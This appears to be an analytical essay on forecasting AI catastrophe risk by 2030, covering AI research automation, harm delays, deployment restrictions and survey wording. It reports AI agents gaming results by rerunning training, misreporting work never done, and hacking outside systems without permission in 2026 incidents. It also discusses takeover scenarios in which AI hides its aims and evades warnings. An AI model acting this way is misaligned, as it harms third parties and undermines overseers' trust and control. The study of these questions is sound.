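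Jaffe and Sherburn found a much slower trend in the same experiments when they ignored computing time and compared only the final scores with the experts'. By that measure, the doubling time has been 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reached a good answer much sooner, but their final answers did not improve to the same degree. Speed alone would not sustain a loop of AI improving AI, because the models would also have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone.

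Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the models' best runs, and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so a short task with a clear score may not require invention. The clear score helped the models a good deal. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

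Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time, and its results were compared with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed down training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

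Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that relied on such work would need people to check all of it. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still did not match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea can be as hard for them as coming up with one. All of this evidence is based on a single human paper, and Owen and Bye stress that models a year older would have done far worse.

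Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents still more freedom. They asked an agent running on Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit for each question. The agent did all the engineering without help. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

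The logs show that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the research, often for the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The sample was only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of their view that AI does much better on tasks a computer can check than on open-ended ones.

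But other groups have found similar weaknesses. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to papers by scientists at US national laboratories, in fields from plasma physics to machine learning. None of the follow-ups met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its records. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and the estimated figure for other researchers was 77%.

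The failures on open-ended research support Kapoor and colleagues, and anyone else who expects the need for human judgment to slow AI-driven AI research for some time. They are weaker evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities. Yudkowsky's view allows for systems that lack something essential until they suddenly gain it, and a forecaster who agrees with him would expect systems to do badly on tests like these right up to that point. The tests also used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

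Whether AI research by AIs can sustain itself could depend on how much human judgment it still needs. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend in research taste into two existing forecasting models, and call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's August settings, the trend raised the chance that improving taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit from 51% to 88%, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. These increases assume that the trend continues, and that the parts of research taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast.

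They also used the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by about 17% for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual effect at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps researchers. Adding the gains from better experiments makes progress self-sustaining for most of the values they consider plausible, but only if AI directs all the research and no money goes to human researchers. If people still account for a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the more optimistic half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget.

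## The delay between danger, harm and recognition

Even if AI becomes dangerous very soon, a forecast for 2030 counts only harm done by then. An AI catastrophe has at least four dates. The arrival date is when a system that can cause the catastrophe first exists. The point of no return is when people can no longer prevent or reverse the outcome. The threshold date is when the harm becomes large enough to meet the definition in the question. The recognition date is when people realise AI is the cause. In the model given earlier, the delay L runs from the arrival date to the threshold date.

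A sudden attack could put all four dates within a few months of each other, but they could also be decades apart. Recognition could come early enough for people to act, only after the deaths, or never.

Two forecasters could both expect AI to take irreversible control of the world's armies and power grids in 2029, and people to start dying in huge numbers in 2036, yet give different dates for the catastrophe. One might say 2029, because nobody could stop it after that, and the other 2036. Christiano's September 2026 warning about an irreversible loss of control was about the point of no return, while LEAP's catastrophe question is about the date when harm reaches a set threshold. A person could therefore consistently give a high probability to the first happening by 2030 and a very low probability to the second happening by then.

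### A delay of one year or ten

Suppose dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of 2028, and otherwise never arrives. If it arrives, it has a 20% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, so the eventual risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The risk by the end of 2030 is that 10% multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe, if it happens, comes within two years of the AI's arrival.

The simplest assumption is that the delay is exponential, so if a catastrophe is coming, it is equally likely to happen in the next month however long people have already waited. With a mean delay of m years, the chance that it happens within two years is 1 − exp(−2/m). If the mean is one year, that chance is 86% and the risk by the end of 2030 is 8.6%, compared with 18% and 1.8% if the mean is ten years.

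An exponential delay doesn't suit a catastrophe that has to build up over time, because it makes the first month as dangerous as any other. In the last row of the table, the delay instead consists of four stages that must happen in order, each with an exponential delay averaging two and a half years, so the total still averages ten years.

| Delay after dangerous AI arrives | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
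|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, mean of one year | 8.6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One stage, mean of ten years | 1.8% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Four stages, mean of ten years in total | 0.09% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 10% |

These three forecasters agree on when dangerous AI might arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and the total risk this century, but the first forecaster's estimate for 2030 is 95 times as high as the third's. Differences in the expected delay alone can produce the same kind of disagreement as differences in takeoff speed or arrival dates, though none of the surveys described earlier reports how long its forecasters expect this delay to last.

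### Ten per cent within five years

The five-year limit in the usual definition of an AI catastrophe also excludes slow catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only deaths among people who were alive when the five years began, so at a steady pace AI would have to kill about 2.1% of them a year to reach the 10% threshold. If AI killed 1% of people every year for thirty years, about a quarter of the original population would die, but a survey using this definition would never count that as a catastrophe because no five-year period would reach even 5%. Blake, the sceptic who wondered why an AI wouldn't just sterilise humanity slowly, described a case that is even harder to count, because the point of no return would come at once but the people already alive would die of old age.

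For a question about 2030, the deadline is stricter than the five-year rule. If dangerous AI arrives at the end of 2028, it would have to kill more than 800 million people within two years to count, or over 400 million a year. The institute's summary of results doesn't specify whether the five-year period must end by the deadline or only begin by then. If it only has to begin by the end of 2030, deaths up to the end of 2035 could count. The forecaster who expects an exponential delay averaging ten years could then raise their answer from 1.8% to as much as 5%, while the one who expects a one-year delay would go from 8.6% to at most 10%.

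### How a catastrophe could take decades

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two relatively slow paths to AI catastrophe. He argued that catastrophe probably won't involve a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

The first starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, which is not quite the same as preventing crime. As AI gets better at pursuing the measure, the difference grows, and the police may end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. The same happens in companies and legislatures. People do get richer for a while, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Any country that slows down also falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most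 people agreed that things had gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper". It needn't involve mass death, so it might never show up in the answer to a question that counts deaths.

On the second path, some AI systems learn to seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as this helps them. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. The long delay on this path comes before the point of no return, and the deaths could follow quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which smaller disruptions gradually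 weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and generate the tax revenue, that reason disappears. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. At first the economy would probably boom, and people could live well on investments or government payments while losing their say in how things are run. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people could no longer afford what they need to survive. Any mass deaths would come near the end of this process, perhaps long after anyone could have stopped it.

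Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the danger and responding may not be enough, because fixing one problem can make another worse. If the government shares out the profits from AI, for example, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. It is also hard to measure how much influence people have lost. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

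The paper gives reasons this could happen but no timetable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The longer the process takes, the more chances progress has to stall and people have to change course. So a forecaster who lengthens the delay in the model should usually also lower q, the chance that dangerous AI ever leads to catastrophe, unless they think people won't be able to use the extra time.

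### Why it could take months

The routes to disaster that Scribner describes could be much faster. Someone could use AI to create a biological weapon, or an AI system that had escaped human control could attack infrastructure on a huge scale. Neither would require society to hand over its economy to AI first. A person who wants to cause mass death has little reason to wait once they have the means, and an engineered disease could spread around the world in months.

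A fast takeoff would also shorten the delay. Christiano wrote in the same essay that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar picture of a sudden takeover, with the same problems developing inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. A misaligned system might also lose its chance to take over if it waited, since its developers could retrain it or a rival could build a stronger system.

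But a quick takeover doesn't have to kill people quickly. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would have a reason to keep them alive, perhaps for years. In that case the point of no return would come early, long before the threshold date.

Someone who gives equal odds to the one-year delay and the four-stage delay in the table gets a risk of about 4.4% by the end of 2030. As with the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, the faster possibility, here the one-year delay, accounts for nearly all of that risk.

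### Smaller disasters as warnings

LEAP's ninth round also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

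Multiplying these medians gives a rough probability of 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The experts' figure is around fifty times their 0.3% probability of a catastrophe by 2030. Even so, both figures imply that a disaster of this size probably won't happen by 2031, and so probably won't prompt action before then.

Forecasters most often expected the event to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate attacks using AI. If a faulty power grid killed 60 people, the response might include better grid testing, but people might learn little about how to control a superintelligent system.

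The panel disagreed about whether such warnings would bring protective rules in time, as James and Riley did in the 2023 study. Christiano's essay objects to relying on warnings because they might never come. He thought that people might not make a serious effort until they had a clear warning, but that if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. An AI capable of taking over might also be good at avoiding anything that would warn people.

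How much a warning helps also depends on the delay. Suppose an alarming accident happens at the end of 2028, just as dangerous AI arrives, and people respond with protections that take three years to put in place and then work perfectly. In the earlier example, this lowers the eventual risk from 10% to only 9.5% if the delay averages one year, because most of the catastrophes would happen before the protections were in place. With an exponential delay averaging ten years, the risk falls to 2.6%, and with the four-stage delay it falls to 0.3%. The protections don't change the risk by the end of 2030 in any of the three cases, because they arrive a year later.

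So disagreement about how well warnings will work can also lead to different long-term forecasts. A forecaster who expects a slow catastrophe and still puts the risk this century at 10% must think either that warnings will mostly fail or that AI would be far more dangerous without them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that warnings will mostly fail.

### How long discovery took in 2026

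In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their systems had acted on outside computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. The dates give some idea of how long people take to discover that an AI has done something it shouldn't.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three other incidents | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 30 |
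| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May | Weeks before September 4 | September 4 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 8 | July 20 | July 21 |

The longest known gap was about seven months, for an incident that Anthropic's first search missed, according to a later assessment by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the other three incidents on the second day of that search. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) gives the dates for Google, which learned of its incidents from the outside company running the tests.

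In the German case, a moderator was already deleting the agents' pages in June, but outside researchers didn't uncover the activity until late August. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks before it became public.

The Hugging Face attack has the shortest gap, 12 days, but only if the count begins on July 8. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activity leading up to the attack began in May. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged some of this activity on June 27, but the run continued until July 4, so an alert did not mean that anyone understood what was happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous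 AI agent system. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later, on July 19, and connected it to the attack on July 20.

Understanding the cause took even longer. On July 30 Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing their tasks.

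Lags like these would make little difference to the date of a catastrophe. Nobody would overlook 800 million deaths, and only the cause could be in doubt. If a question required people to recognise AI as the cause by the end of 2030, and recognition took three months, the estimates in the example would fall only from 8.6% to 8.3% and from 1.8% to 1.6%.

The lags matter more before the point of no return. If an AI needed four months to put itself beyond human control, people who took three months to notice would have one month left to stop it. But the incidents are an imperfect guide to that situation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and more capable ones might hide their actions better. Developers have also improved their monitoring since the summer. And the table includes only discovered incidents,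 so it leaves out any that have stayed hidden longer.

Both sides of the dispute about warnings can cite the same dates. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later, so one company's warning quickly exposed a problem at another. But the activity on the German wiki had already been going on since May, and outsiders took another month to find it.

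## Restrictions that delay or prevent dangerous deployment

People who notice a dangerous system in time still need a way to hold it back. A deployment gate is a test, rule or decision that a system must pass before its developer releases or uses it. In the earlier model, a gate can add to G, the delay that restrictions impose, or lower q, the chance that dangerous AI ever leads to catastrophe. A forecaster who expects gates only to postpone the danger will lower their estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 but barely change their estimate for 2100. One who expects developers to use the time to make their systems safe will lower both.

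### What a wait is worth

The table adds a gate to the example used for the delay before harm, in which dangerous AI had a 50% chance of arriving at the end of 2028 and, if it arrived, a 20% chance (q) of eventually causing a catastrophe. In the last row, researchers use the year to halve the danger, so q falls from 20% to 10%.

| Gate | By end of 2030, if harm takes one year on average | By end of 2030, if it takes ten | By end of 2100 |
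|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 90-day wait, nothing fixed | 8.3% | 1.6% | 10% |
| One-year wait, nothing fixed | 6.3% | 0.95% | 10% |
| One-year wait, half the danger removed | 3.2% | 0.48% | 5% |

Pure delay can therefore make two people disagree about 2030 while they agree about 2100. In this example, the gate would have to hold for 22 or 23 of the 24 months before the deadline to cut the 2030 figure by a factor of ten. If dangerous AI came later, in July 2030, a six-month gate would be enough to remove all the risk before 2031.

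Most people who want to slow AI down hope for the result in the last row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thinks that safe AI is possible and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. The two disagree about how much a month of delay improves safety. If Lifland is right, waiting a year might leave the risk for the century not far below 10%.

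Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposed principles for a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

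This speed limit mostly delays A, the arrival of dangerous AI, because it slows the feedback loop in which each model helps to build its successor. If dangerous AI is four generations away, four waits of 90 days could together postpone it by up to a year, and the 2030 forecast in the first column would fall from 8.6% to 6.3%. Waits of 60 days would lower the forecast to 7.4%, and waits of 14 days only to 8.4%. These reductions are upper limits, since researchers would keep working with older models during each wait.

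### Will anyone hold a system back?

Some developers have already limited or delayed the release of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected companies and agencies. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix vulnerabilities in their own systems and browsers, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Each flaw they fixed would make the model less dangerous in the hands of a later attacker, so the delay could reduce harm as well as postpone it. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on September 30 Google similarly withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

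A forecaster who expects every leading company to hold back models that look dangerous can count on some delay even if governments do nothing. But a company that holds a model back gives up revenue and can reverse its decision at any time. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

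LEAP's ninth round asked when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. If each date means the end of the year, the experts' figures imply a hazard rate of about 11% a year through 2028, 20% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 17% a year from 2031 to 2034.

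Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that models were already dangerous enough to justify one. They saw the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger, because Article 93 would allow the European Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments don't need to act if companies hold models back voluntarily. They also thought governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom stop its publication in advance.

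The survey closed on June 10. Two days later, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The institute did not count the directive as a restriction on an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. On June 26 the government let a group of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the directive. Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, returned to public use on July 1.

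OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are a closer case. OpenAI first released them to only a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because the government asked it to. That happened before general release, but a request is not clearly a restriction. The institute said it would watch whether the government's actions over GPT-5.6 and related models met its criteria.

The United States also has a more general, voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House says lobbying reportedly reduced this from 90 days. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has most of what a workable system would need, except that it isn't mandatory. By October the government had not published the resulting framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s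 New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

These events suggest that the experts' 25% by 2028 was too low, at least for government action broadly defined, since the US government forced two leading models offline within days of the survey. They also give some support to the forecasters who expected a later date, because the directive came after release and the framework depends on cooperation. For estimating the risk of catastrophe, however, how long a restriction lasts and which systems it covers matter more than whether it meets the institute's criteria. The directive kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days. In the example above, a hold of that length would lower the 2030 forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

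A lasting system of controls is a much stronger assumption than a single restriction. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report little expectation that the US federal government will adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. A forecaster can agree with them and still give a high probability on LEAP's question.

Companies have held models back in Europe, though rarely because of catastrophic risk. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence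 that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models only became enforceable in August 2026, after the period studied.

Most of these cases provide little evidence about G, since a model that Americans can use has already been released. Users in the EU once waited 71 days for the web version of the top-ranked model, Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build applications with it from the start. A European rule would delay a catastrophe only if it stopped the company from releasing the model anywhere, or if the harm had to start in Europe.

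### Systems inside the company and systems outside its control

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Most of the incidents of 2026 began during companies' own tests, so this concern is not just theoretical. If half of all potential catastrophes would start inside a company, a one-year delay on public release would cut the 2030 forecast in the first column only to 7.5%, compared with 6.3% if the delay also covered internal use.

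Existing rules differ in whether they cover more than release. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they consider the risks acceptable, but the companies make these decisions themselves. In the UK, a parliamentary committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of controls on internal deployment and training, and of a power to stop. The UK would therefore probably need new legislation to impose the kind of restriction LEAP asked about, unless a company agreed to it.

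Even a gate that covers everything one company does works only until another company can build the same thing without one. If a rival with no restrictions catches up after six months, a one-year gate delays the danger by only six months, and the 2030 forecast falls to 7.8%. The rival also weakens any effect on q, because the first company's safety work reduces the danger from the rival's system only if the rival copies that work or the first company's system can protect people from the rival's. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that international agreement is therefore necessary.

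Open-weight models are even harder to restrict. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating such models.

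The number of developers at the frontier also matters, because each one must pass a gate or decide to hold back. At a 2023 workshop on AI policy held by the forecasting platform Metaculus, participants put the chance of more than ten developers being at the frontier in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered a typical question, so the 17-point difference is a rough guess. Both estimates are above 50%, which suggests that participants didn't expect hardware policy alone to keep the number of frontier developers small.

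### Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic

Few studies have asked forecasters how much a particular safeguard would reduce a particular danger. The most detailed is a 2025 study of biological risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then gave the same probability on the assumption that AI had reached various abilities, and again with safeguards in place. These were the median experts' answers:

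| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their frontier models' weights private and prevent jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. The other was a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Together, the two safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI.

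Unlike a delay, such safeguards lower the hazard for as long as they remain in force. If the figures for 2028 applied to every year from 2027 to 2030, the risk over the four years would be about 4.9% without safeguards and 1.6% with them. If governments and companies took until the end of 2028 to introduce them, the risk would be 3.3%. The starting date would matter less over a longer period, provided the safeguards lasted.

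The 0.4% estimate applies only if both safeguards work. An open-weight model with the same abilities would defeat the first, though an attacker might still need to order DNA from a company that checks its customers.

Not all experts expect safeguards to work this well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from around the world judged five of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, even assuming that companies and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations". One of the five combined weapons and cyberattacks. Another was inequality and unemployment, so "catastrophic" evidently covered more than mass death. "Pragmatic" measures may also be weaker than the two specific safeguards in the epidemic study, which respondents could assume were fully in place.

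Most of the study's experts had expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If they had taken their own conditional forecasts literally, they would have raised their estimate of the danger in 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later randomised trial of whether AI help mattered in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant.

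Before the results, the median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%. Afterwards, the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. High scores on a written test had proved a poor sign of practical help, at least with the models of 2025. Models have improved a lot since the trial, and it didn't measure how much today's would help.

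An AI catastrophe would also have to kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic that kills 100,000. Screening DNA orders might stop an amateur who wants to make influenza, but a superintelligent system could have other methods. The study is better evidence that forecasters think a well-chosen safeguard can matter than of how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### When rules follow danger

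Comparing the forecast risk of catastrophe if governments impose a restriction with the risk if they don't can mislead about what the restriction achieves. Alexander (2026) explains why in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Someone might ask in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if electing Democrats doesn't harm the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might continue into 2027.

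Regulation of AI has the same problem, since governments are more likely to act when AI looks dangerous. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that the next few years will be alarming and 70% that they will be calm. This forecaster believes that a restriction would halve the risk in either case:

| Next few years | Chance that governments act | Catastrophe risk without a restriction | With one |
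|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming (30%) | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Calm (70%) | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

The forecaster thinks the risk would be 3.7% if governments never restricted AI and 1.85% if they always did. But most of the cases in which governments act are alarming ones, so when asked for the risk if they restrict AI, the forecaster should answer 4%, compared with 1.8% if they don't. A reader who took these answers for cause and effect would wrongly conclude that restriction more than doubles the risk.

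The LEAP panellists who expected an early restriction reasoned much like this forecaster. They thought it would come because models had become dangerous. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes making this link between danger and restriction explicit. AI forecasting systems with access to each company's code and research notes would estimate the probability of specific disasters, and high estimates would trigger regulation. Regulated AI would then usually be more dangerous than unregulated AI, even if every regulation worked.

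The remedy is to hold the danger fixed while changing the rule. The epidemic study partly did this by telling experts what AI could do before asking about safeguards. This removed the most obvious source of confusion, though the experts could still have imagined that a country with strict DNA screening differs in other ways, for example because it has just suffered an attack. Alexander describes a more thorough version in which AI forecasters work through more combinations of circumstances than a person could handle and compare cases that differ only in the policy.

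The white paper for AIRO, the dashboard of AI models' forecasts, includes preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies. The Forecasting Research Institute presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how policy affects catastrophic risk. Whether the forecasts can show this depends on how well the models separate a policy's effects from those of the conditions that produce it. About a year ago, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the forecasting experts Alexander spoke to think the models are still behind the best human forecasters. The institute is now testing conditional forecasting in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

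## How wording, thresholds and very small numbers change the answers

People who believe the same thing can give very different numbers in two surveys if the surveys count different outcomes or require answers in different forms. Some of the apparent disagreement about 2030 may therefore come from differences between the questionnaires.

### A 21.5% chance of what?

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The study divided AI risk into 24 areas. Experts rated only the areas they knew about, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters.

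For each area, the experts split 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These were the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome in four of the areas:

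| Risk area | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Without new safeguards, the average was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With safeguards, it was at least 5% in every area and above 10% in five.

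These figures differ so much from the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 partly because "catastrophic" had a much lower threshold here. According to the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or reached the top level in any of eight other categories. Global democratic collapse and a global loss of privacy both qualified. An event's worst harm set its level, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count.

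LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the Delphi sense, and thinks one in fifty of those would kill that many people, should put the chance of the larger disaster at 0.4%. The threshold matters for LEAP's own experts too. Their answers imply a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 for an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion.

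Besides using a different threshold, the Delphi study reported means, while LEAP and the 2022 tournament reported medians. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is 6.9%. Asking experts to divide 100 points among five levels may also have raised the Delphi figures, because an expert with no idea what to expect who gave each level 20 points would have put catastrophe at 20%. According to the study, people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may also be unusually worried about it, especially in their own specialities.

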